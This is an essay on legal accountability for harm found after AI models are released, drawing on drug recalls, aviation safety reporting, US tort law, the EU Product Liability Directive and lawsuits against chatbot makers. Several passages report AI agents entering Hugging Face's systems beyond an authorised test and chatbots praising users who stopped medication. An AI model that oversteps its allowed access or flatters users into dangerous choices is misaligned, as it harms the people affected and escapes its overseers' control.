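There is no good count of how often released AI models cause serious harm, but medicine has better records. Downing and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2001 and 2010. Safety problems that emerged later led to three withdrawals, 61 of the FDA's most serious label warnings and 59 safety announcements. These actions affected 71 of the drugs, or 32%. For half of those 71, the first action came more than 4.2 years after approval.

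These drugs had all passed formal trials, so later harm is weak evidence that a maker was careless. The trials usually enrol fewer than a thousand patients, and a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 will rarely appear in them. AI tests have the same problem. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000. A developer that tests 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it. If the public has ten million conversations a day with the assistant, it will give dangerous advice about 100 times a day.

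Only three of the 123 safety actions were withdrawals, because most of the drugs still did more good than harm once doctors knew about the risk. Regulators who equate AI accountability mainly with the power to recall a model may be preparing for the remedy they will need least often.

AI medical devices offer a closer comparison in some ways. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Tinglong Dai and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised. Sixty of them, about 6%, had been recalled, 182 times in total, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The 6% figure does not show that the devices are safer than drugs, because many were new and had had little time to fail. A device "recall" in the US can also be as minor as a software correction.

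The device recalls suggest that an AI developer should watch a model most closely in the first year after release. The drug study suggests that some harms could take years to emerge, by which time the developer will have replaced the model several times. If a chatbot slowly worsened some users' mental health, researchers might establish the link only after the company had retired it. To correct the harm, the company would then have to check whether its newer models do the same, which it could do only if it had kept the old model, its test results and some record of how people used it.

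### The price of candour

A record that helps a developer correct a fault can also help somebody sue the developer. Suppose an engineer in the medicine case writes in the third month that the assistant is telling people to stop taking their tablets and that the team should have tested for this. The note may get the fault fixed sooner, but it is also evidence that the company knew about the danger from that day, and an admission that the test was obvious. The company's lawyers may prefer the engineer to report the fault by telephone, so that there is no written record.

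American law partly protects companies that correct a fault. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant can't use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent before it. Without that rule, adding a filter could look like an admission of negligence. But many courts protect only the improvement and let the jury see the investigation that led to it, so the rule encourages a company to fix a fault more than to explain what caused it.

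Companies can also run an investigation through their lawyers and try to keep the results confidential. According to OpenAI's technical report, the experts the company retained after the Hugging Face breach, including CrowdStrike, were assisting its outside counsel. This is normal practice, but it doesn't always keep the results confidential. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, after finding that the bank would have needed much the same report even without a lawsuit. Rulings like this might lead a cautious company to order a less useful report.

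OpenAI still published a detailed 38-page account and conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Anthropic disclosed a false tip that the police had filed as spam. Developers evidently disclose some incidents despite the fear of litigation. But these incidents did limited damage, and in the larger of the two the victim had already gone public. They are weak evidence of what a company would publish if it alone knew that its model had contributed to hundreds of strokes.

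Staying silent about a danger also carries legal risks. A company that knew of a danger and acted quickly is in a much better position than one that knew and did nothing, and hiding a danger may increase the damages if it comes out. A company has the most to lose by disclosing harm when the harm has already happened and nobody else is likely to discover it, which is also when the public most needs the disclosure.

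There is some evidence that admitting mistakes can reduce legal claims. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation where staff had been at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) found that the monthly rate of new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, and that of lawsuits from 2.1 to 0.8. The study covered one health system and had no comparison group, and claims may have been falling elsewhere in the state. AI developers would also find it harder than hospitals to apologise and offer compensation, because they often can't identify the people their models have harmed.

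### Protected reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had passed the warning to other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded with a system for reporting such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could take away their licences, so NASA, the space agency, took over the reports in 1976. It removes identifying details, then publishes warnings and makes the reports available for research. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The protection does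 not cover crimes or accidents.

AI has plenty of near misses worth collecting, such as the agents' messages that an OpenAI team saw in May. A body with no power to punish could take reports from any developer and warn the rest. But anonymity would be harder to protect, because a description of an unusual failure could identify which of five or six companies reported it. Developers would also worry about rivals learning how their systems work.

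The greater difficulty is deciding whom to protect. The NASA system mostly protects individuals from punishment for honest mistakes. AI incidents often result from a company's choices about testing, staffing and release dates, and excusing the company would weaken its incentive to choose well. A sensible version for AI would protect employees who report in good faith and prevent claimants from using the report itself as evidence, but claimants could still sue and obtain the underlying records. This version could also exclude harm that the company knew about and did not correct.

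### Independent investigation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the accidents that NASA's system leaves out. It is separate from the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. It can require companies to hand over records. Manufacturers and airlines supply engineers to help establish the facts, but lawyers and insurers may not take part. The Board then publishes its view of the probable cause and makes recommendations. These are not binding, but the FAA must reply to those addressed to it.

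Congress has barred claimants from using the Board's own reports in a suit for damages, but they can still use its investigators' factual reports. Victims therefore get the evidence, and a court must decide for itself who was at fault. This is a reasonable answer to the candour problem, because the investigators can write frankly about causes without deciding a lawsuit.

A similar public board for AI would suit the Hugging Face breach, which was a single event with detailed records and involved several companies. OpenAI chose its own reviewers, and could have chosen none. A public board could investigate without an invitation, and could ask why the staff let the test continue on 27 June. It would have to compete with developers to hire people who understand frontier models. It would also need a law requiring companies to record what their agents do, just as airliners are required to carry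 flight recorders.

An investigation board would be less suited to harm like that in the medicine case. The harm would appear as a slightly higher number of strokes among millions of users, with no single accident to examine, and finding it takes the statistical methods that drug regulators use. A board could investigate why the company ignored complaints, but somebody else would probably have to show first that the advice was hurting people.

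Aviation investigators also work slowly. A full NTSB inquiry often takes a year or more, by which time an AI developer may have released several new models. International aviation rules reduce the problem by calling for a preliminary report within 30 days, and American airlines must notify the Board of an accident immediately. OpenAI emailed Australia 29 days after it recorded the Medicare breach, which is within the time limit for a preliminary report but about four weeks too late for an immediate notification.

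## Legal responsibility for harm discovered after release

Investigators can explain how an accident happened, but a court decides whether anyone must pay for it. A developer that is sued will often say it did not know about the fault when it released the model. Even if that is true, a court may find that the developer should have known, or that it learned of the fault later and did too little. Under some laws, the developer must pay because its product was unsafe, no matter how careful the developer was.

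### What the developer could have known, and when

Suppose the assistant in the medicine case persuades three people to stop taking blood thinners, and each of them has a stroke. Ana has hers in the first month, before anyone has complained. Ben has his in the fourth month, after weeks of complaints. Clara also has hers in the fourth month, but she was using an app from a health-coaching company. That company had licensed the model, retrained it to be more encouraging, and removed an instruction to refer questions about medicines to a doctor.

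Ana's claim depends on what the developer could have known at release. Courts consider what a careful developer would have discovered as well as what its staff actually knew, so a company can't avoid responsibility by not looking. A tester could have found this fault by asking about a few common drugs. In 2025, ChatGPT also reportedly praised a user who gave up medication, which gave every later developer a reason to test for the same problem. As companies publish more incidents, fewer faults will count as unforeseeable.

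Executives' public warnings may also become evidence of what companies foresaw. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Behind the Curtain* that no industry has documented its own foreseeable risks as loudly as AI. They add that developers can use the same record to argue that they warned people and worked to reduce the danger. Speeches about human extinction would not help Ana much, because she needs evidence that a developer could have foreseen bad advice about medicines. An internal memo on sycophancy would help her more.

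Ben can also use everything the developer learned before his stroke. A complaint normally counts as notice to the company once it reaches staff whose job is to handle complaints, even if no manager reads it.

Suppose that two years later researchers find a flaw in a standard training method that no earlier test could have revealed. Their discovery could help prove that a fault caused the assistant's bad advice to all three patients, but it can't show that the developer was careless. Whether the developer has to pay anyway depends on which country's law applies.

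### Negligence, element by element

In a negligence claim, the injured person has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused their injury, and that the injury is of a kind that courts compensate.

**Duty** is usually the easiest to prove. In MacPherson v. Buick (1916), New York's highest court held that a carmaker owed a duty of care to a driver who had bought his car from a dealer. One of the car's wheels, made by another company, had collapsed. By the same reasoning, the AI developer probably owes Clara a duty, even though she never dealt with the developer. A court might hesitate to extend the duty to people who never used the assistant, such as a pedestrian hit by a driver who had stopped taking epilepsy tablets.

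**Breach** means failing to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, deciding a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour, expressed the idea as a comparison. A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution when:

cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a careful developer would have estimated a 10% chance of a fault like this before release. If the fault exists, it seriously injures four people a month, at a cost of $500,000 each, and the developer takes five months to correct it. The harm would then be $10 million, so the expected harm before release is $1 million. A test that catches the fault half the time would prevent $500,000 of harm on average, so the developer should have run it if it cost $200,000.

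Blocking every question about medicines is a more expensive precaution, costing, say, $1 million a month in lost business and lost help for other users. Suppose the developer estimates at release that there is a 10% chance of a fault that would cause $2 million of harm a month. The block would then prevent an average of only $200,000 of harm a month, so a careful developer could reasonably decide against it. Once complaints have raised that estimate to 90%, the same block would prevent an average of $1.8 million of harm a month and becomes a reasonable precaution.

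Juries rarely see figures like these, and mostly decide whether the company behaved as a reasonable one would have. The developer can point out that its rivals don't test for this fault either, but it may still be found liable. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing forecasts that working radios would have picked up. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand's court still held the owner responsible.

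**Causation** is harder for Ana to prove than breach. She has to show that she would more likely than not have escaped the stroke if the developer had run the test. A 50% chance that the test would have caught the fault is not enough, so the developer could have been careless in skipping it and still owe her nothing. She would need an expert to persuade the court that a competent test would probably have caught the fault. Ben has an easier argument, because a block in the third month would have stopped the advice he received in the fourth. Both must also show that they would have kept taking their tablets if the assistant had not encouraged them to stop.

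The harm must also be of a foreseeable kind. The developer didn't have to foresee the drug, the patient or the wording of the advice, as long as it could have foreseen that people might stop taking medicines they needed.

**Damage** is easy to show when someone has had a stroke. Courts are more reluctant to compensate purely financial losses or distress without a physical injury.

### Unsafe designs and missing warnings

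A product liability claim is about the product as well as the company's conduct. American courts allow claims over badly made copies, unsafe designs and inadequate warnings. Copies of a model are normally identical, so AI cases mostly concern designs and warnings.

Some states treat a design as defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Others weigh its risks against its benefits and usually require the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative. Ana could propose a filter, a different training method, or an earlier version of the assistant that sent such questions to a doctor. In most states she would need to show that the alternative was feasible when the developer supplied the assistant and that the danger was foreseeable, which makes her claim similar to one for negligence.

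Courts have occasionally gone further. In 1982 New Jersey's supreme court held that asbestos companies could be liable for failing to warn about a danger even if nobody could have known of it at the time. Two years later it limited that ruling to the facts of the case, and most American courts still hold makers liable for failing to warn only if they knew about the danger or could have discovered it. An American patient harmed by the training flaw that researchers find only after two years would therefore probably receive nothing.

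The developer also has to warn users about foreseeable dangers that they may not recognise. A line under the chat window telling people to check medical advice with a doctor would help the developer's defence. But a jury might find the line inadequate if the assistant then told Ana that her doctor was too cautious. A warning also doesn't excuse the developer for a design it could easily have made safer.

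### Duties that continue after the sale

In the 1950s General Motors learned that the power brakes on some of its new Buicks could fail. It sent dealers repair kits but did not warn the owners. One owner brought in a car whose brakes had failed, and a mechanic who forgot about the fault drove it into a colleague, who lost a leg. Michigan's supreme court held in 1959 that the company should have warned owners once it discovered the danger.

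Many American states now recognise a duty to warn after sale, though its scope varies. Under the test set out by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors that summarises the law, the duty applies when a reasonable seller would give a warning. The seller must know, or have reason to know, of a substantial risk. It must also be able to identify people who probably don't know about the danger and give them a warning they can act on. The risk must be great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

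The duty to recall is much narrower. According to the Institute, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a statute or an official order required the recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. Recalls are expensive, and a court hearing one injury case is poorly placed to decide whether millions of products should be recalled.

These limits matter less for a hosted assistant. General Motors had handed over its cars, but the AI developer supplies its service again in every conversation. When Ben asks about his tablets in the fourth month, he can argue that the developer is knowingly providing a dangerous service, rather than that it failed to retrieve an old one. The developer can also warn him on the screen he is already reading. These limits matter more for a model with published weights, because the developer may not know who has a copy.

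Clara's claim depends on whether the coaching company's alterations caused the harmful advice. Her lawyers could test this by asking the original model the same questions. If it gives the same advice, the developer's own fault probably contributed to her stroke. If it recommends seeing a doctor, the coaching company is mainly to blame, although a developer that sells retraining tools can hardly claim that it couldn't have foreseen retraining.

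| American claim against the developer | Ana, month one | Ben, month four | Clara, altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless testing before release | Good, if a proper test would probably have caught the fault | The same as Ana's | Weaker, unless the original model had the fault too |
| Slow response to complaints | None, because nobody had complained | Strong | Good, if the developer knew and did not tell the coaching company |
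| Unsafe design | Good, if a safer design was feasible | At least as good as Ana's | Depends on whether the alterations created the danger |
| Failure to warn | Depends on whether the danger was foreseeable | Strong, because the developer had notice | Depends on what the developer told the coaching company |

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A model released in November 2026 therefore stays under the 1985 directive unless a later change is substantial enough to make it legally a new product. Lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product under the 1985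 directive.

The new text settles that argument by defining software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free products are covered too if a company supplies them in the course of business. Open-source software is exempt when somebody develops or supplies it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is responsible for its defects.

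#### Advice as a product

The directive also excludes "information", such as the contents of an e-book. That could be a problem for all three patients, because they were hurt by advice. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

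A developer could argue that its assistant's answers are like that column. The patients would reply that the defect is in the software, which generates the dangerous answers as it runs, and that the directive expressly recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". Their reading fits better with the decision to include AI systems, many of which only produce answers. But no court can have applied the new text to a chatbot yet, and the Court of Justice may have to settle the point.

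#### Continuing control

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including reasonable misuse, and any ability the product has to learn after release. The directive's introductory paragraphs add that a manufacturer should remain liable for harm if it designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour". This is the passage that most directly addresses a developer's claim that it did not expect its model's behaviour. A manufacturer also cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect in the small print.

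A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after it placed the product on the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so the developer of a hosted assistant keeps control for as long as the service runs. The directive does not itself require updates, but a manufacturer that fails to supply one needed for safety may be liable for the resulting harm.

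A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as a manufacturer. Clara could therefore sue the coaching company. If the original model was also defective and the developer had agreed to its use in the app, she could also sue the developer as the maker of a component. In that case, she could recover the whole amount from either company. The developer would not be liable if it proved that the defect came from the app's design or from the coaching company's instructions.

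#### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The developer must then hand over relevant evidence, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. Ana might ask for the results of medical tests, and Ben for the complaints and the dates staff opened them. If the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes the product was defective.

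The court also presumes a defect if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury. Once a defect is proven and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

Another presumption was written with complex technology in mind. If the defect or the link is still excessively difficult to prove despite the disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the disputed fact is likely. A patient does not have to explain how a model works to qualify. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with records showing that Ben had decided to stop his tablets before he opened the assistant.

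#### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The developer can also escape liability through the development risk defence, by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not what the company knew. The defence would therefore not excuse a developer that never asked its assistant about blood thinners, but it might excuse one whose assistant had the hidden training flaw.

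It is less clear when the knowledge must have been available. The defence refers to knowledge when the product went on the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". If researchers publish the flaw in the second month, the developer can't tell Ben in the fourth that nobody could have found it. A court might hold that the discovery defeats the defence even against Ana, because the developer still controlled the assistant. Or it might decide that only knowledge available before her stroke counts, which seems fairer to the developer but gives less weight to the wording.

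Claimants have three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Their rights normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. Developers replace models quickly, so claimants may find it harder to get a copy of the version that caused the harm than to meet these deadlines.

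The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not financial loss alone. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, a bank that leaves its AI agent's losses with the client. A client who loses money that way would have to rely on another law.

#### Which countries have adopted it

Countries have to write the directive into national law before people can use it against a company, and many are late. In June 2026, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found no significant public progress in 13 countries, including France, Spain and Poland. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) listed Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted their laws. Germany's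 parliament followed in October, according to a press release from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament when Januschewsky reported on it on 4 December in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. If that is impossible, an injured person may have a claim against the state but can't enforce the directive directly against a private developer.

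National laws also differ. Countries may keep existing rules that deny manufacturers the development risk defence, and Finland plans to do so. Germany, the Netherlands and most other countries that have published a text allow the defence, some with exceptions. Finland and Sweden also propose to drop the word "excessive" from the presumption about difficult evidence. Ana could therefore lose her case over the hidden training flaw in Germany but win it in Finland.

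### The American lawsuits so far

No American court has yet fully resolved legal responsibility for harm discovered after release. The main cases have produced early rulings, settlements and many allegations that no jury has tested.

#### Garcia and the end of Character.AI

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI chatbot app, in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the app was dangerously designed and that the company had failed to warn parents. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations.

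At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether they would justify a claim. The ruling therefore established that such a case could proceed, without deciding whether the app was defective or had caused the boy's death. In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others. Her case ended without a verdict or an appeal ruling, so other courts are free to disagree with the Florida judge.

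Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with debts of more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that the company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company also cited the high cost of developing its business.

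Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license some of the company's intellectual property and buy certain legal claims the company held. A firm called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the app. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), puts that bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration, while The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Together the two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash, less than the known debts even before the cost of the bankruptcy. Both sales still needed the court's approval, at a hearing due on 7 and 8 December.

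The bankruptcy makes the company a clear example of a judgment-proof defendant, one without enough money to pay the damages a court might award. Bankruptcy generally halts private lawsuits against a company, and injured people usually share what remains after secured creditors and the costs of the case are paid. They may do better if the company had insurance or if another defendant can pay. According to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows. A user who discovers an old injury next year might therefore find the same app still running under a new owner who owes them nothing.

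State officials have more room to act, because bankruptcy does not generally stop them from enforcing safety laws. On 14 October a coalition of attorneys general told the court that any sale must deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reported. They reserved the right to object. The company says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to the new owner.

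#### Raine and the states' suits against OpenAI

The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. They say the company rushed GPT-4o to market and that the model's design encouraged dependence. OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that Raine misused the service and that ChatGPT repeatedly told him to seek help. No court appears to have decided yet which account is right.

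Raine's conversations with ChatGPT went on for months, which could matter if the case reaches a jury. The family can argue about what OpenAI should have noticed during that time, as well as what it should have tested before release. A jury might excuse the release and still find that the company ignored warnings in its own records.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. It faced more than a dozen private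 suits at the same time.

Suits like these could avoid some of the difficulties Ana faces. State consumer-protection laws generally let an attorney general seek penalties against a company that misled the public, without having to prove that its product caused each person's injury. The court would focus on what the company told customers and whether it was true. A developer that innocently called its assistant safe in the first month would have a much weaker defence if it repeated the claim in the fourth month, after receiving the complaints.

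#### A suit to stop development

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit organisations, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. They want the court to prevent harm rather than award compensation afterwards. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* seeks an injunction, a court order that would make the companies stop the conduct at issue. The complaint relies heavily on the year's incidents with AI agents and on executives' predictions of catastrophe. It also cites a statement in Anthropic's filing to sell shares that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

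The companies can't easily claim that they had no warning, since the nonprofits are quoting the companies' own words. But foreseeing a danger does not make it unlawful to build the product. California law lets private parties bring this kind of claim only if the unlawful or unfair practice has cost them money or property. A judge would also have to decide which AI research to stop and when it could resume. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported lawyers' doubts about suits of this kind in September. The court had not ruled on these arguments by early December.

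### What still stands in a claimant's way

#### Proving the cause

A model can give different answers to the same question, so a patient may be unable to reproduce the conversation that led to an injury if they did not save it. Showing that a conversation changed what somebody did is hardest in suicide cases, because courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold others responsible for a person's decision to end their life. Courts make exceptions, for example when the defendant had a special responsibility for that person, and lawyers are now testing how far those exceptions extend to chatbots.

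American claimants can demand documents before trial, and a court may punish a company that destroys them. But the EU's presumptions help claimants more, because a patient who shows that a defect was a likely cause of harm may not have to prove the rest.

#### Contracts that move the blame

A developer's contract may require the deployer to check the model, supervise its use and pay for any claims. This makes sense when the deployer knows more about the setting, as a hospital does about its patients, but it works badly when only the developer can find or repair the fault. A small coaching company might also promise to cover all the developer's losses and then go bankrupt after the first claim.

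Such a contract determines which of the two companies bears the cost. Clara never signed it, so it normally can't take away her claim against either company. Ana and Ben accepted the developer's own terms, which might cap damages or send disputes to private arbitration. American courts often enforce arbitration clauses but are much less willing to enforce a waiver of liability for physical injury. Under the EU directive, no contract can limit or exclude an injured person's rights.

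#### Speech or product

In 1991 a federal appeals court considered the case of two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and eating a poisonous mushroom. The court refused to treat the book's contents as a product, partly to protect the free exchange of ideas. But it accepted that courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, because pilots use them more like a compass than a book.

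An AI assistant is like the encyclopedia when a user asks it to explain a philosopher, and closer to a chart when a user types in a weight and asks for a dose. The judge in Garcia's case declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, and avoided some of the difficulty by focusing on the app's design. Claims about missing age checks or ignored complaints fit this approach easily, but Ana's claim is harder to fit because it is difficult to describe the defect in her assistant without describing what it told her.

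Developers may also cite Section 230, an American law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. VandeHei and Allen think the law is unlikely to help them, because a chatbot company's own system generates the answer. That seems right for advice like Ana's, though the case would be less clear for a chatbot that repeats someone else's web page.

#### Hacking without intent

Prosecutors face a gap in the law when an AI agent breaks into a computer, because the main American hacking law punishes people who intentionally gain access without permission. OpenAI intended its models to attack a test system in July 2026, but it says it never meant them to enter Hugging Face's system. Prosecutors can't charge an agent, and carelessness by the people who ran the test is not intent. They would have a stronger case with evidence that staff knew an agent was inside somebody else's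 system and let it continue.

Stanciuc reported that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law in Houston, warned that nobody might be legally responsible if an AI agent did something a person could be prosecuted for. His warning is more convincing for criminal law than for civil claims. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, told a Senate hearing that victims could still sue under state tort law, which covers negligence, and that the Federal Trade Commission could act against unfair or deceptive practices, according to Roll Call.

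A negligence claim doesn't require intent, so Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI should have contained its agents better, particularly after the alarm on 27 June. But Hugging Face's losses would mostly be staff time, investigation and new security, and many courts limit negligence claims for purely financial loss. Even if Hugging Face proved that OpenAI had been careless, it might recover very little.

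## Liability without proof of fault

In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was that AI's "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc). Bessent and David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. President Trump has gone further, saying that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

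Taken literally, Bessent's words describe strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Existing American law rarely goes that far. Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's computers during an internal test, although the developer took every reasonable precaution. Prosecutors probably have no case because nobody intended the break-in, and a negligence claim fails because of the precautions. The hospital would also struggle to bring a product claim, because the developer never supplied the agent to anyone. This is why Gabriel Weil's warning that nobody might be liable for some acts of AI agents is a problem for the administration. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) wants legislators to change the law so that companies answer for what their systems do.

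Liability gives developers a reason to look for dangers before release, as Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out. This is still a good argument for the administration's reliance on liability, but it doesn't show that liability is enough on its own. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, supports holding AI companies liable and complains that Sacks and the investor Joe Lonsdale use the idea to argue against regulation. Shavell's work supports Marcus's objection, since lawsuits do least to deter harms that no company could pay for.

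Some opponents of AI regulation are also wary of liability. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argued in 2025 that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and burden smaller developers. He also thought it premature to rely on negligence and similar doctrines while the industry's norms were still forming. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replied that blocking state law would leave a vacuum. Strict liability would avoid part of Frazier's second objection, because a court would not have to decide what a careful developer normally does.

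### The case for strict liability

Courts already apply strict liability to a few "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues that developing frontier AI is similar. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) also thinks American courts already have a doctrine they can use, because nobody can fully remove the risk that advanced AI poses to computer systems.

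Under the American Law Institute's test, an activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. A developer could argue that AI is in common use because millions of people use chatbots every day. But very few companies train frontier models or test their hacking abilities with the safeguards switched off, so a court might impose liability without fault for those activities but not for an ordinary chatbot. A computer break-in that causes only financial loss might still fall outside the test. Legislators could settle these questions by statute, and the case for doing so depends on five premises.

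#### The developer knows and controls the risk best

The developer chooses the training data, the tests and the safeguards. A small company that builds on the model can rarely inspect or repair it, and a stranger whose computer the model attacks can do even less.

But deployers and users also affect what a model does. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it was unsettled whether users share legal responsibility for what they instruct models to do. Suppose a developer sells its model to 100 clinics. Half are careful and each cause an average of $10,000 of harm a year, while the careless half each cause $200,000. If the developer has to pay for all the harm and can't tell the clinics apart, it will add $105,000 a year to each clinic's bill. The careful clinics will pay $95,000 more than the harm they cause, and the careless ones will have no reason to improve.

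The developer could inspect the clinics, or stop selling to them and open its own medical service. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that developers may move into their customers' businesses in this way. Patients might be safer if one company controlled everything, but they would have fewer companies to choose from. Legislators could weaken the incentive to take over customers' businesses by letting the developer recover its payments from a careless deployer, and the victim would still have to sue only one company.

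#### Victims cannot prove fault from outside

If an AI agent attacks a hospital's computers, the hospital can't see how the developer trained the agent or which alarms the developer's staff ignored. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) calls the need to prove negligence or a defect "an impossible burden".

American claimants may be able to prove that a developer was careless, because they can demand internal documents and draw on the paper trail that VandeHei and Allen describe, but searching it costs money. Under strict liability, they would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to show that the model caused the harm.

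Legislators could keep the fault requirement but make fault easier to prove. They might have courts presume that a developer was careless if it failed to keep records, much as the EU's Product Liability Directive presumes a defect when a company withholds evidence. The difficulty of proving fault therefore supports strict liability only if such presumptions would not be enough.

#### Negligence law ignores how much risky activity a firm undertakes

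In negligence cases, courts ask whether a company was careful in what it did, but seldom whether it should have done less of it. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether negligence liability is adequate if reasonable care can't remove the risk that AI agents will harm outsiders.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 hacking tests a year and takes every reasonable precaution, but each test still causes an average of $30,000 of harm to other people. Four hundred of the tests are worth only $10,000 each to the developer and nothing to anyone else. Under negligence law the developer owes nothing, so it runs them all, and those 400 cause $12 million of harm and $4 million of benefit. Under strict liability it would have to pay for the harm, so it would cancel those 400 and keep the tests worth more than $30,000. A court could in theory find the 400 tests negligent, but judges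 rarely rule on how much of an activity a company should do.

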